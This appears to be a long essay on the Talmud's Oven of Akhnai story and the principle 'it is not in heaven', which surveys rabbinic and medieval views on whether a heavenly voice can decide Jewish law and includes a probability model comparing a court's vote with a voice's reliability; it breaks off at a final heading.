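# The Talmud's "Not in Heaven" and Refusing the Verdict of a Wiser Source

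## The dispute over the oven and how it was decided

The Oven of Akhnai is a story in the Babylonian Talmud, on folio 59 of the tractate Bava Metzia. A group of rabbis outvote a colleague on a point of ritual law and stand by the vote even after a voice from heaven sides with him. God laughs and admits defeat. Rabbis and scholars often cite the story when they discuss the authority of rabbinic courts, and philosophers of law have used it too. Luban (2004), in *The Coiled Serpent of Argument*, notes that the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro opens a survey of authority with it. Shapiro's puzzle is that authorities claim a right to impose their will whether or not their judgments are correct. The story is about as extreme an example as possible, since the rabbis reject God's judgment. It raises the question of how a community can defend its own decision after conceding that the other party knows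 better.

### The sages, their books and the heavenly voice

Torah can mean the five books of Moses or, more broadly, all the Jewish teaching that tradition traces to God's revelation to Moses at Mount Sinai. Halakhah is Jewish law, which covers ritual, civil and moral conduct. Around the year 200, a circle of rabbis under Judah the Prince compiled the Mishnah, a law book made up largely of short disputes, many of them unresolved. Later generations argued over the Mishnah clause by clause, and two collections, the Jerusalem Talmud and the larger Babylonian Talmud, preserve their arguments. The rabbis whose debates and votes these collections record are called the sages. Luban suggests that modern readers think of them as a panel of appeal judges, because their debates end in rulings that bind the community.

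The story takes place in the decades after a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. The Jews had lost the centre of their worship and had no state. Some scholars regrouped at Yavneh, near the coast, under Rabban Gamaliel, the head of their court. They had reason to fear division, because Jewish factions had fought one another before the Temple fell. Later rabbis blamed its destruction on baseless hatred among Jews.

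The rabbis also held that prophecy had ended centuries earlier, with Haggai, Zechariah and Malachi. After that, only the *bat kol* (literally "daughter of a voice") remained, an audible message from heaven that ranks below prophecy and that anyone might hear, righteous or not. The oven story is one of many that include a *bat kol*.

### What the sages disagreed about

Dafyomi.co.il, a Talmud study site, describes the household oven as something like a large clay pot without a base, narrower at the top, which the owner cemented to the floor. Ritual impurity is a legal status unrelated to dirt. It comes from sources such as a corpse or the carcass of certain animals, and it spreads by contact. An earthenware vessel can contract it even without contact, if a source of impurity enters the space inside. Nevins (2008), in *Kelim 5:7*, explains that the only way to purify an earthenware vessel is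 to break it so that it no longer works as a vessel.

Broken pottery cannot become impure, because it is not a vessel. The dispute is over how broken an oven has to be before it stops being a vessel.

Kelim, the Mishnah's tractate on vessels, has several cases on this. *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 5 Mishnah 8* translates one in which someone cuts an oven crosswise into rings, each less than four handbreadths (about a foot) high. This makes the oven clean. If the owner plasters the rings over with clay, the oven can become impure again once a fire has heated it enough to bake spongy cakes. But if he leaves a layer of sand or gravel between the plaster and the rings, the oven stays clean even if a menstruating woman, whose touch ordinarily conveys impurity, bakes in it. Such an oven was presumably useful, since impurity would never require its owner to smash it.

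Akhnai's oven falls between these cases. It has sand between its rings and a coat of clay over the outside. Rabbi Eliezer ben Hyrcanus declares it clean, meaning that it cannot contract impurity, and the other sages declare it unclean. According to Bartenura's commentary, printed with the ruling in *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 5 Mishnah 10*, Eliezer considers the oven as good as broken because of the sand in its joints, while the sages hold that the clay coating joins the pieces into one. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 59a-b* (2016) frames the dispute slightly differently, as whether the oven lost its status when its owner took it apart or was an oven all along because he had made it to be taken apart in this way.

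Each position has some logic. Eliezer focuses on the pieces, which sand keeps apart, while his colleagues focus on the oven in use, which bakes bread like any other. The majority's ruling became the law. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, rules in the chapter *Broken and Reconstructed Ovens* that an oven with sand between its rings and an outer coating of clay can become impure, while one with sand separating the rings from the coating never can.

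*Akhna* is an Aramaic word for a snake. In the Talmud, the Babylonian sage Samuel explains that the oven got this name because the rabbis wound their arguments round it as a snake coils. Luban suspects that the oven's stacked rings simply looked like a snake.

### The signs, the voice and the answer

The story, which Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 59b* gives in Hebrew and English, begins with Eliezer offering every answer in the world and his colleagues accepting none of them. The Talmud records neither his arguments nor any rebuttal. Levisohn, in *Rereading the Story of the Oven of Akhnai*, finds this damning because a typical page of Talmud meets each argument with a counter-argument, and he concludes that the sages refused to listen. That may read too much into the omission, since the storyteller may only have wanted to get to the miracles quickly.

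Eliezer then turned to signs. He said that if the halakhah agreed with him, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree tore loose and moved a hundred cubits (about fifty metres), or four hundred by another account. The sages replied that one does not bring proof from a carob tree. He called on a stream, which ran backwards, and they gave him the same answer. He called on the walls of the study hall, which began to topple inwards. This time Rabbi Joshua alone spoke up, scolding the walls and asking what business it was of theirs when scholars contend over halakhah. The walls did not fall, out of respect for Joshua, but they did not straighten either, out of respect for Eliezer, and they are still leaning.

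Eliezer's colleagues object to the kind of evidence he offers, though none of them denies that the tree moved or accuses him of a trick. What a tree does has no bearing on whether clay-coated rings make a vessel, and a judge can rule evidence inadmissible without thinking it false. The Jerusalem Talmud's version has a tighter test. In the translation in hebrewbible.app's *Talmud for Exodus 23:2*, Eliezer first tells the carob to uproot itself if the law follows his colleagues, and it stays put. He then tells it to uproot itself if the law follows him, and it does. He repeats the pair of commands to send the tree back, with the same result. The first command in each pair serves as a control, but the decision still doesn't change. Rabbi Hanina comments that God gave the Torah on the terms that the majority decides.

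In the Babylonian version, Rabbi Eliezer's last appeal was for heaven to prove him right. A voice from heaven then asked why the other sages were disputing with him, when the halakhah agrees with him everywhere.

The earlier reply does not answer the voice, at least not without further argument. Unlike the carob tree, the voice makes a statement about the law, and it speaks for the lawgiver. Luban imagines James Madison walking into the Supreme Court to tell the justices what he meant by the Constitution, and the justices sending him away. Joshua stood and quoted three Hebrew words from Deuteronomy 30:12: "It is not in heaven."

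Rabbi Jeremiah, who lived some two centuries later, explains in the Talmud what Joshua meant. The Torah was already given at Sinai, he says, and we pay no attention to a heavenly voice because God wrote in the Torah at Sinai, "After a majority to incline" (Exodus 23:2). (Luban notes that one modern edition assigns this speech to Joshua himself.) Jeremiah adds a separate claim to Joshua's statement that the law is not in heaven. He says that a majority of sages decides the law, and he cites God's own text as his warrant.

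Rabbi Natan later met the prophet Elijah, who in the Bible goes up to heaven alive and in rabbinic legend comes back to visit scholars, and asked him what God had done at that moment. Elijah said that God laughed and said, "My sons have defeated Me, My sons have defeated Me." That is the wording of the older translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*. In Sefaria's version God smiles, which Luban thinks is the more accurate verb, though he doubts the difference matters. Joshua did not yet have any assurance of God's approval when he spoke, and the only report of it is in a book that rabbis compiled. The tale then continues with the sages' ban on Eliezer, ruined harvests and the death of Rabban Gamaliel.

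### The two verses in their own settings

Joshua's words come from a speech that Moses makes to the Israelites shortly before his death. Moses tells them that the commandment is neither too baffling for them nor beyond reach. It is not in heaven, so they need not ask who will go up and fetch it, and it is not across the sea. It is very close, in their mouths and in their hearts. According to an essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, the medieval commentator Abraham Ibn Ezra reads this as assuring the people that the Torah is neither beyond their understanding nor far away.

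In Deuteronomy, "not in heaven" means that no one can excuse themselves from keeping the law by saying it is too remote. Moses does not say that God has given up his say in what the law means. The rabbis in the study hall also did not have to go up to heaven for the answer, because a voice from heaven had already given it to them.

Joshua used the verse as rabbis generally used verses, and other sages put the same words to different uses. Sefaria's *It Is Not in Heaven* places beside the oven story a passage in which Avdimi bar Hama takes them as a lesson in effort, because if the Torah were in heaven, you would have to go up after it. Levisohn cites Rava, who takes them to mean that the Torah is not to be found in anyone who thinks himself as high above it as the sky.

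Luban connects the plain sense of the verse to Joshua's by arguing that if the law is within ordinary reach, as Moses says, then a reading that cannot persuade a roomful of rabbis without help from heaven is too fancy to be the law. This is ingenious, but a roomful of rabbis can reject a sound argument for bad reasons, such as pride or a grudge, and even if Moses is right that people *can* understand the law, they may not have done so.

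Jeremiah's use of Exodus 23:2 is harder to justify. The verse is a warning to people taking part in lawsuits, and its Hebrew is difficult. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Exod 23:2*, a guide for Bible translators, translates the opening literally as an order not to be "after many" for evil, and reports that interpreters take the "many" as the crowd, the majority or the mighty. The 1985 Jewish Publication Society version, quoted in Sefaria's *Side with the Majority?*, translates the word as the mighty and forbids perverse testimony in their favour. In all of these readings, the closing words, "after many to incline", are part of what the verse forbids, but Jeremiah quotes them without the "not".

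Jeremiah did not invent this reading. The medieval commentator Rashi, in WideTorah's *Exodus 23:2*, explains that the rabbis divided the verse into three separate rules for courts. Judges may not sentence a man to death on a majority of one. A judge may not speak against the view of the presiding judge. The last words, read on their own, command judges to follow a majority. Luban explains that the rabbis believed every word of scripture comes from God, so each fragment conveys a truth of its own and an interpreter may use it apart from the words around it. To someone who does not share that belief, Luban says, Jeremiah seems to have won by cheating.

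Majority rule was in regular use. Hartman Institute's *Mishpatim Does the Majority Rule* quotes a passage from another tractate, Sanhedrin, in which the court declares a thing impure if most of its members say it is. So the dispute over the oven was decided by the ordinary procedure. But Luban observes that even if we accept the rule, Jeremiah still has to show that the command to follow the majority outranks the heavenly voice, and that it holds when the majority is demonstrably wrong. At least one later authority puts a condition on the rule that makes both harder to show. The medieval catalogue of commandments in Sefaria's *Sefer HaChinukh 78* applies the rule only when the two sides are equally learned, since a few sages should outweigh a crowd of ignorant people. The dispute over the oven may not meet that condition, because the heavenly voice implies that Eliezer and his colleagues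 were not equals.

### Three things the story may concede

The sages who refuse the heavenly voice may still grant that it is real, that it is wiser than they are, or that it is right about this oven. These are separate admissions. A listener can accept that a voice came from heaven and still doubt that it carried God's considered judgment. He can also think a source wiser than himself in general but mistaken on the point at hand.

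The voice seems to be real. Joshua answers it, and Jeremiah gives a rule that covers all heavenly voices without calling this one fake. Elijah's report also makes little sense unless the rabbis had contradicted God.

The story never says that the heavenly voice, or *bat kol*, is wiser than the rabbis, though Jeremiah comes close when he addresses the author of the Torah as "You". Believers in an all-knowing God could hardly claim to understand his law better than he does, but they could question whether a *bat kol*, which ranks below prophecy, fully conveys what he thinks.

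Readers disagree about whether the voice was right about the oven. Luban thinks that in the story the legal question plainly has one correct answer and Eliezer has it, and that the voice is there to establish this. Levisohn points out that the voice never mentions the oven. It says that the halakhah agrees with Eliezer everywhere, which is a claim about the man that Eliezer had never made for himself. It also gives no reasons, so the sages learn nothing new about sand and clay. Still, "everywhere" includes this oven, and neither Joshua nor Jeremiah replies that the voice is mistaken. If Luban is right, a defence of the sages that depends on Eliezer's having been wrong does not fit the story.

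## When Jewish law accepts a heavenly message

The sages rejected a heavenly voice's ruling on Akhnai's oven, but the Talmud credits another heavenly voice with one of the most basic rulings in Jewish law. In the first century, two schools of sages, the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, disagreed about many laws. In the Talmud's account of how the rivalry ended (Eruvin 13b), translated in Posen Library's *Hillel and Shammai*, each house insisted for three years that the law followed its own view. Then a heavenly voice declared that the opinions of both were "words of the living God", but that the law follows the House of Hillel. The Talmud explains that Hillel's followers earned this by being agreeable and patient, and by teaching their opponents' views before their own. Nobody in the account objects that the law is not in heaven. In his column *"It Is Not in Heaven": A Look at Rules*,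 the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham calls the decision in Hillel's favor the most emphatic ruling in the history of Jewish law.

### Numbers against sharper minds

Hillel's house had more members than Shammai's, so majority rule should have settled the law in its favor without any help from heaven. But according to one view in the Talmud (Yevamot 14a, given in Hebrew and English in Hadran's *Yevamot 14*), a majority decides only when the two sides are equally wise, and Shammai's people were sharper. *Sefer HaChinukh* later put the same condition on majority rule. Abraham points out that a vote on whether numbers or wisdom should decide would not have helped, because Shammai's people would have replied that wisdom decides and that they had more of it.

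The disagreement affected whom people could marry. In biblical law, when a man died childless, his brother had to marry the widow or release her in a ceremony. Sometimes the dead man left two wives, one of whom was the surviving brother's daughter, whom he could not marry. The House of Shammai let him marry the other wife, but the House of Hillel held that this union was so gravely forbidden that any child of it would be a *mamzer*, a person whom most other Jews may not marry. The Talmud says that the two houses still married into each other's families. It suggests that Shammai's people told Hillel's people which matches to avoid.

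That arrangement makes sense only if Shammai's followers acted on their own rulings, and later sages disagreed about whether they did. Some said they never did. Others said they did, and the Talmud considers whether they could have continued after the heavenly voice ruled against them. It answers that they could, if they agreed with Rabbi Joshua that one pays no attention to a heavenly voice. An old teaching elsewhere in Eruvin says that the law always follows Hillel's house, but that anyone who prefers Shammai's may follow it. Steinsaltz Center (2013) explains that this can be resolved the same way, by reading it as Joshua's view, or by saying that people were free to choose only until the voice spoke. The Jerusalem Talmud takes the second approach in a passage quoted by Sefaria, which says that the law follows Hillel's house in every case after the voice.

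In these discussions, Joshua's refusal is one opinion, and other sages let a heavenly voice settle the law. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the oven story settles the question, since God himself seems to approve of Joshua in that story.

The two voices also conflict with each other. Kramer (2025), in the Hebrew essay *Mi Ba-Rosh?* (roughly, "Who Comes First?"), notes that the Talmud several times calls Rabbi Eliezer a *shammuti*, which the Jerusalem Talmud takes to mean that he followed the House of Shammai. One voice therefore said the law agrees everywhere with a follower of Shammai, and the other said it agrees with Hillel. A community that wanted to obey both would have to decide by its own reasoning which voice to follow where they conflict.

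### Forgotten laws and an argument in heaven

In both of these stories, the sages respond to a message from heaven. In the tractate Temurah (16a; full text on Sefaria), the people want their leaders to consult heaven, and the leaders refuse. According to one tradition there, Israel forgot three thousand laws while mourning for Moses. The people told Joshua, Moses' successor, to ask for the laws back, and he answered, "It is not in heaven." Generations later, the people asked the prophet Samuel to do the same. He quoted Leviticus 27:34, "These are the commandments," as proof that a prophet may no longer introduce anything new.

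Ohr Somayach's *Temurah 16* reports how Maharsha, a commentator who worked in Poland around 1600, explained why Joshua and Samuel cited different verses. Joshua had already heard the lost laws from Moses, so Samuel's verse, which rules out introducing anything new, would not have ruled out recovering them. Joshua therefore needed the broader verse, which leaves even the clarification of an existing law to the sages.

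A second tradition on the same page is harsher. Shortly before his death, Moses invites Joshua to raise any doubts he has, and Joshua replies that he has never left his teacher's side. He immediately forgets three hundred laws and acquires seven hundred doubts, and the people want to kill him. God tells him that giving him the answers is impossible and that he should keep the people busy with a war. (The Hebrew gives no reason why it is impossible. Sefaria's English adds one, that the Torah is not in heaven.)

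Othniel, a later leader, restored some of what Israel had lost. He used sharp reasoning to recover 1,700 inferences, verbal analogies and fine points of the scribes. Reasoning can plausibly recover much of this material, because someone who still has the premises can work out an inference again. Nobody in the passage recovers the three thousand laws or the three hundred.

This refusal goes further than the one over the oven. Rabbi Jeremiah's argument doesn't apply, because no majority opposes heaven here. Nor are the people defending a decision of their own. They have lost the law and would gladly accept it from a source they know to be wiser, but their leaders still won't ask.

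The third case, in Hadran's *Bava Metzia 86*, comes from the same tractate as the oven story and takes place partly in heaven. Rabbah bar Nahmani, a Babylonian sage, was fleeing the king's officers. His enemies had accused him of keeping twelve thousand men from paying the head tax for two months a year, because they came to study with him. While he hid in a swamp, God and the heavenly academy were arguing about a skin disease. The sufferer is impure if a bright spot appears on the skin before a white hair does, and pure if the hair comes first. For cases where nobody knows which came first, God said pure and everyone else in the academy said impure.

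They agreed to let Rabbah decide, since he had once said he was unrivalled in this branch of law. The Angel of Death had to take his soul to bring him to heaven, but could not get near him while he was studying. Then the wind rustled in the reeds, and Rabbah mistook the sound for cavalry and said he would rather die than fall into the government's hands. He died saying "pure, pure".

The oven story gives humans the final say over God, but in this legend the academy didn't treat its majority's ruling against God as final. It sent for an expert, Rabbah, who agreed with God. In both stories, God's opinion doesn't win simply because it is God's. The legend may have more to do with honouring Rabbah than with legal procedure, and it decides no case on earth.

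### Three rules for heavenly evidence

Medieval scholars had to explain why the law follows the heavenly voice that backed Hillel's house but not the one that backed Eliezer. The Tosafot, twelfth- and thirteenth-century glosses on the Talmud by French and German scholars, offer two answers.

One answer is that a heavenly voice normally settles the law, but something was wrong with the one that supported Eliezer in the oven dispute. Bednarsh explains in *Lo Ba-Shamayim Hi* that Eliezer had demanded a sign from heaven in front of his colleagues, so they could suspect that the voice came only to save his honour. Under this rule, heavenly evidence counts unless there is good reason to suspect it. Aspaqlaria's *The Legislative Authority of a Bas Qol* (2005) lists two explanations by Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century Tunisian scholar, that also treat the oven dispute as an exception to the usual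 authority of heavenly voices.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Authority, Heavenly Voices and the Interpretation of Torah* suggests that the Tosafot may have been unable to imagine sages consciously ignoring what they knew to be correct. If so, their answer defends the sages by denying that they ever conceded Eliezer was right, and it doesn't help a community that has conceded that a wiser source is right. It also fits the story badly, because Joshua and Jeremiah each give a reason for ignoring the voice and neither mentions Eliezer's honour.

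The other answer takes Jeremiah's words literally and holds that the voice for Eliezer failed because it contradicted a majority. The voice for Hillel's house agreed with the majority and was needed only because Shammai's house was sharper. Bednarsh draws from this a general rule that heaven may decide when the ordinary procedure cannot. Taragin, in *Relying On A Bat Kol or Other Non-Rational Halakhic Sources*, reads it much more narrowly. He thinks the voice confirmed that the usual majority rule still applied, and that the case of Hillel and Shammai is the only one in which a voice can do this.

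Abraham sees a problem in the Tosafot's reasoning. If a minority's sharpness doesn't count against the majority's numbers, the majority had already won and the voice was unnecessary. If it does count, the voice overrode a legitimate claim under the rules. He proposes on the Tosafot's behalf that the voice clarified the rule itself, so that "majority" means a majority of people even when the minority is wiser. But this lets heaven decide how humans must count, which is arguably a bigger concession than letting it decide about one oven.

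Abraham prefers to say that the heavenly voice settled only the disputes between the houses of Hillel and Shammai. The Talmud, after all, explains the ruling by good manners and doesn't mention which house was larger.

Shammai's followers could also have accepted the deadlock rule and still ignored the voice. Abraham thinks they would have seen no deadlock, because in their view the procedure had already produced an answer, that the sharper side wins. To them, the voice contradicted that answer just as the other voice had contradicted the majority over the oven. If the law accepts a heavenly voice only when the procedure is deadlocked, someone has to decide when it is deadlocked, and the parties may disagree.

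The Tosafot admit that Joshua's words, "It is not in heaven", go further than either of their answers, because the phrase implies that one should never listen to any heavenly voice. Jeremiah's appeal to the majority excludes only a voice that contradicts the majority. The dispute about scope is therefore partly about which of the two men gave the real reason.

Maimonides sides with the wider reading. In his introduction to the Mishnah, part of which Sefaria translates, he explains that disputes arose because sages reasoned differently from the same principles, and that the majority then settled them. He then imagines a thousand prophets, all as great as Elijah and Elisha, who reach one conclusion by reasoning, and a thousand and one sages who reach the opposite. The law follows the sages. The prophets lose by a single vote, which means that Maimonides counts their opinions like anyone else's,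 and two more prophets would presumably have reversed the result.

A prophet may not claim that God told him the answer to a legal question. Bednarsh summarises the ninth chapter of the *Foundations of the Torah*, the opening part of Maimonides' code, as ruling that anyone who uses supernatural proof to add, remove or change commandments is a false prophet and liable to death. The same applies to someone who only claims that heaven told him which side of an existing dispute the law follows, even if the dispute is unresolved.

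This rule fits Temurah very well, since Joshua won't ask there even though he has no other answer. It fits the case of the House of Hillel less well. Bednarsh concludes that for Maimonides the law must follow the House of Hillel because most later sages found its reasoning better, not because of the voice. The discussion in Yevamot lends this a little support, since one view there holds that the House of Hillel prevailed by its majority before the voice spoke. But the Jerusalem Talmud distinguishes between the time before the voice and the time after it, which is hard to explain if the voice changed nothing.

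### Rulings from dreams

Some medieval authorities still looked to heaven for rulings. Taragin cites Abraham ben David of Posquières (Ra'avad), a contemporary critic of Maimonides. Maimonides ruled that a myrtle branch with its top cut off is fit for use at the festival of Sukkot. Ra'avad disagreed, and in defence of his view he wrote that the holy spirit had been present in his study hall for many years.

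Jacob of Marvège, a French scholar of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, regularly put legal questions to heaven, received the answers in dreams and published them in *Responsa from Heaven*. Bednarsh thinks that Maimonides could never have written such a book but that either answer in the Tosafot could allow for it. The dreams were not meant to protect anyone's honour, and they presumably dealt with questions that ordinary argument had left open.

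This may be too generous to Jacob. In Taragin's account of the honour rule, the sages distrusted the heavenly voice that supported Eliezer because he had summoned it, and Jacob summoned all his answers. The deadlock rule would also require someone to check, for each question, that ordinary argument had failed.

Ovadia Yosef, a leading twentieth-century authority and chief rabbi in Israel, rejected the book altogether. According to Bednarsh, he argued that even the Tosafot trusted only a voice or other supernatural event that many people had witnessed, and that a dream reflects the dreamer's thoughts and need not come from heaven. This objection is about proof, so Yosef could accept heaven's right to settle an open question and still refuse to take Jacob's word that it had done so.

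### A deadlocked court hears a voice

Suppose twenty-two judges split evenly over whether an oven is pure. No one will change sides, no default rule for doubtful cases applies, and a heavenly voice that nobody asked for tells them it is pure.

If they follow the honour rule, they should declare the oven pure. Nobody's reputation is at stake and nobody called for a sign, so they have no reason to suspect the message. The deadlock rule gives the same result as Bednarsh understands it, but probably not on Taragin's narrower reading, because there is no majority for the voice to confirm.

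Now suppose that one judge changes his mind, so that twelve judges hold the oven impure and ten hold it pure. Under the honour rule the voice still prevails, because a change in the vote doesn't make it less trustworthy. Under the deadlock rule the judges ignore the voice, because they now have an answer of their own. They may still think the voice as wise as before, and may even believe it is right about the oven.

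For Maimonides, the voice has no weight in either vote, and a judge who cited it as proof would risk a charge of false prophecy. That leaves the evenly split court deadlocked, a serious matter in Jewish law. In the Yevamot discussion that Hadran translates, the sages read a verse in Deuteronomy as a ban on splitting into factions. Rava, a Babylonian sage, tolerates two courts in one town that rule differently, but says the verse forbids a single court in which half the judges rule one way and half the other.

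Abraham asks what Rabbi Joshua would have done in such a deadlock. His own principle would have required him to leave the question open forever. Abraham is sure that he would have listened to the voice instead, because a community needs a decision and a rule must yield when it makes one impossible. This is a guess about Rabbi Joshua's character. As a guess about the tradition, the biblical Joshua's conduct in Temurah counts against it, since he preferred to go without the laws rather than ask heaven for them. Maimonides could reply that later sages may eventually form a majority, as he thinks they did for Hillel's house. But that could take generations, and the oven's owner needs a ruling sooner.

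Taragin also suggests that Maimonides may have been willing to accept a reasoned argument from heaven. Maimonides objects to prophecy in legal argument because it replaces reasoning, and the Talmud has examples of prophets who influenced the law by arguing for their views. If the voice explained why sand between the rings keeps an oven pure, the judges could examine the argument as they would a colleague's. If one of them was persuaded and changed his vote, the court would have a majority for purity without relying on heaven's authority.

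## The defence that the voice could not be trusted

The least rebellious explanation of the refusal is that the sages were trying to rule on the oven as God would. Their evidence of his will was the Torah, which he had given in public and which they had studied all their lives, and a voice that had just spoken in the study hall. The two conflicted, and the sages went with the better evidence. On this reading they did not knowingly act against God's will, so nobody has to explain how believers could do so.

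### Nissim Gaon's two answers

Nissim Gaon asked how the sages could rule against heaven if the point of keeping the law is to do what God wants. His first answer, as Bednarsh explains it, depends on the voice's statement that the law follows Eliezer "in every place". Those last three words look superfluous, because Eliezer had asked about only one oven. Nissim Gaon takes them as a hint that the law follows Eliezer everywhere except in this case, though most readers, and presumably Eliezer himself, take them as extra support for him. On Nissim Gaon's reading, the majority did what the voice told them. Aspaqlaria adds that the voice may even have led them to their decision.

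This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scene. The voice begins by asking the sages why they are disputing with Eliezer, which is an odd rebuke if they were right to do so. Joshua doesn't seem to have noticed a hint either, since he would hardly have replied that the law is not in heaven if he thought the voice agreed with him. Under this reading, the sages would also have had to follow Eliezer in every other dispute, but they went on to ban him.

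In his second answer, Nissim Gaon admits that the sages disregarded the voice but denies that they went against God's opinion. He says God sent the voice to test whether they would stay loyal to the law when a miracle contradicted it. God's real opinion was the one they had reached by the law's own procedure, so they passed. In this answer, as in the Tosafot's honour rule, God sends a message he does not mean and trusts the sages to recognise this.

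### Signs that come true for a false prophet

The idea of a misleading miracle comes from the Torah itself, in Deuteronomy 13, which *Can a False Prophet Perform Miracles?* (Lockshin, 2018) translates and discusses. A prophet or a dreamer announces a sign, the sign comes true, and he says, "Let us follow other gods." The people must not listen to him, because God is testing whether they love him with all their heart and soul.

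Early rabbis disagreed about whether God would give idolaters miraculous powers. Yossi the Galilean thought he would give them power even over the sun, moon and stars. Akiva could not believe that God would stop the sun for idolaters, and he took the passage to mean true prophets who later turned false. Lockshin objects that this does not explain why God would let traitors keep their powers. Nissim Gaon needs something close to Yossi's view, since he has God himself sending a misleading voice, which anyone who shares Akiva's scruple will find difficult to accept.

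Medieval commentators tried to explain how a false prophet's sign could come true. Abraham Ibn Ezra mentions a suggestion that the false prophet had overheard a true prophet's prediction and passed it off as his own. He himself thinks that the "signs" are symbolic acts, like Isaiah walking about naked and barefoot, and that the test is that God lets the false prophet live. His contemporary Rashbam believed that God made a world in which people can foretell the future by sorcery and other forbidden means, and that Israel earns merit by not believing those who do. Rashbam's view would give listeners a reason to ask where any voice came from, but the Talmud says that this one came from heaven.

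The harder problem is how anyone recognises a test. In Deuteronomy the people already know they must not worship other gods. Nissim of Marseilles, a fourteenth-century commentator whom Lockshin quotes, says the test shows whether people hold to the truth because they understand it. Someone who does will not doubt it when he sees a wonder.

The sages could not be as certain about the oven as about idolatry. A learned colleague disagreed with them, and whether sand between the rings stops an oven from being a vessel is a much less obvious question. But they did know that the Torah, as they read it, told them to follow the majority. The voice can count as a test if it was tempting them to break that command, and Nissim Gaon may have had this in mind. The defence then depends on the majority rule, which still leaves Luban's question of whether that rule holds even when the majority is demonstrably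 wrong.

If God sometimes tests people with messages he does not mean, listeners may end up trusting a voice only when it agrees with what they already think, and then it can never correct them. Nissim Gaon, who normally lets a heavenly voice settle the law, presumably didn't want this.

### Why wonders leave doubt

Maimonides has a more general reason to distrust signs. In the eighth chapter of the *Foundations of the Torah*, he writes that anyone who believes because of a wonder still has some doubt, since sorcery might have produced it. Moses performed wonders to meet practical needs, such as drowning the Egyptians and feeding the people. Israel believed in him because they themselves heard God speak to him at Sinai, not because of his wonders. Maimonides compares Moses and the people to two witnesses of the same event, neither of whom has to prove it to the other.

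Later prophets have a weaker claim than Moses. People obey a prophet who performs a wonder because Moses commanded them to, just as a court must rule on the word of two witnesses without knowing whether they are lying. So nobody can use a wonder to dispute Moses' own prophecy, any more than witnesses can convince a man that something he saw happened differently.

This is probably the best argument for distrusting the voice in the oven dispute. If people have reason to heed a sign only because the Torah tells them to, a sign cannot give them a reason to set aside the Torah's other rules, including the rule to follow the majority.

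But the mere possibility of sorcery does not justify the sages' refusal to listen, since the courts in Maimonides' comparison act on testimony that may be false. The sages also heard the voice themselves, as Israel had at Sinai, though the audience at Sinai was a whole nation. And the voice took a side in an argument about what Moses' law requires, without disputing his prophecy.

According to Bednarsh, the fourteenth-century Spanish scholar Nissim of Gerona held that anyone can examine an argument and perhaps find the mistake in it, whereas a charlatan can fake a wonder well enough to fool a crowd and even great sages. A court that listens only to arguments should therefore get the law right more often than one that also accepts wonders as evidence.

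The contrast is less sharp in another of his discourses, which AishDas' *Derashos haRan* gives in Hebrew and English. There he explains that God performed the wonders of the Exodus in Egypt because it was full of magicians, who could tell a real miracle from a trick. He also explains that God left Moses with a speech impediment so that nobody could say Israel followed him for his eloquence, since smooth talkers have been known to draw crowds and pass off lies as truth. So experts can check wonders, and arguments can deceive. Still, the sages were experts in argument and had no special skill in detecting fake miracles, so they had a fair reason to prefer the evidence they could judge.

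In a further discourse, translated in Sefaria's *Derashot HaRan*, Nissim of Gerona leaves the testing of prophets to the sages. Deuteronomy 18 says that if a prediction fails, God did not send it, but Nissim points out that a prediction that comes true may still not be from God. The sages therefore set their own conditions for a prophet, such as wisdom, strength and wealth, and a prophet who told people to ignore the sages would get no hearing. This arrangement protects the community against impostors, but it also means that the sages decide whether to believe a voice that tells them they are wrong.

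A more radical way to discount the signs is to deny that they happened. In *Aggadeta and its Interpretation*, Sari reads them in the manner of Maimonides, as symbols of Eliezer's merits. The carob, which in other stories feeds people who are content with little, represents his simple life. The stream represents his humility, and the walls represent his long hours in the study hall. On this reading, his colleagues reply that good character does not make a legal argument correct. But Sari leaves the voice for another time, and it would be harder to treat as a symbol of good character.

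### Seventy-one judges and a voice

An example with invented figures shows how reliable a voice would have to be to do better than a court's vote. The high court in the Temple had seventy-one members, who voted when none of them knew of an existing ruling. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each judge independently has only a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 36 judges are. The chance of that is the sum, for every k from 36 to 71, of C(71, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(71−k), where C(71, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 71. It comes to about 0.956, so the court gets the answer right about 96% of the time.

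Suppose that a genuine heavenly voice is always right and a fake one is right half the time. If a share g of all such voices is genuine, a voice is right with probability g + (1 − g)/2, or (1 + g)/2. The court's own vote is right with probability 0.956, so the court should believe the voice over its vote only if more than about 91% of such voices are genuine.

Suppose a voice speaks in each of a thousand disputes, and 900 of the voices are genuine and 100 are fake. The genuine voices contradict the court's majority only when it is wrong, which happens about 40 times, while the fake ones contradict it about 50 times. So although nine in ten voices are genuine, most of those that contradict the court are fake, and the court is right in slightly more than half of these conflicts.

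The margin of the vote also matters. If the court splits 36 to 35, all but one of the votes cancel out, and the majority is only 60% likely to be right, no better than a single judge. The court should then believe the voice if more than 20% of voices are genuine. If the vote is 70 to 1, which is closer to Eliezer's situation, then by the same calculation the court should ignore the voice unless fewer than one voice in about 700 billion is fake.

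That last figure is not credible, because it assumes that seventy judges reached the same answer independently, and real judges share teachers, books and habits of thought. If the seventy-one instead come from eleven schools of six or seven judges each, and every school votes as one, the court has only eleven independent opinions and its majority is right about 75% of the time. The voice is then more likely to be right than the court if more than about 51% of voices are genuine. If all the judges repeat one teacher's answer, the court is right 60% of the time and the threshold falls to 20%, however many judges there are.

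Jewish law partly protects judges from one another's influence. Sari notes that judges must rule by their own understanding and may not defer even to the leading sage of their generation. In capital cases the junior judges speak first, so that the senior ones do not sway them. But Eliezer's colleagues had been arguing with him together, and they may have reached near-unanimity partly by influencing one another, which would make their vote weaker evidence than it looks.

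A defence based on reliability does not help the sages if they concede that the voice is genuine and right. In the illustration, g is then 1 and the voice is never wrong, while the court still errs about 4% of the time, so reliability gives the court no reason to prefer its own vote.

Nissim of Gerona concedes this. In the discourse on the Exodus, he writes that everyone could see that Eliezer was closer to the truth, that his signs were genuine and that heaven had ruled in his favour. In his account, the sages knew that their ruling was contrary to the truth and kept to it. His argument about forgery can therefore explain why a lawgiver would exclude signs as a general rule, but not why a court should apply the rule when it knows that the signs are true. He justifies that by the worth of the legal system as a whole.

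### God's admission of defeat

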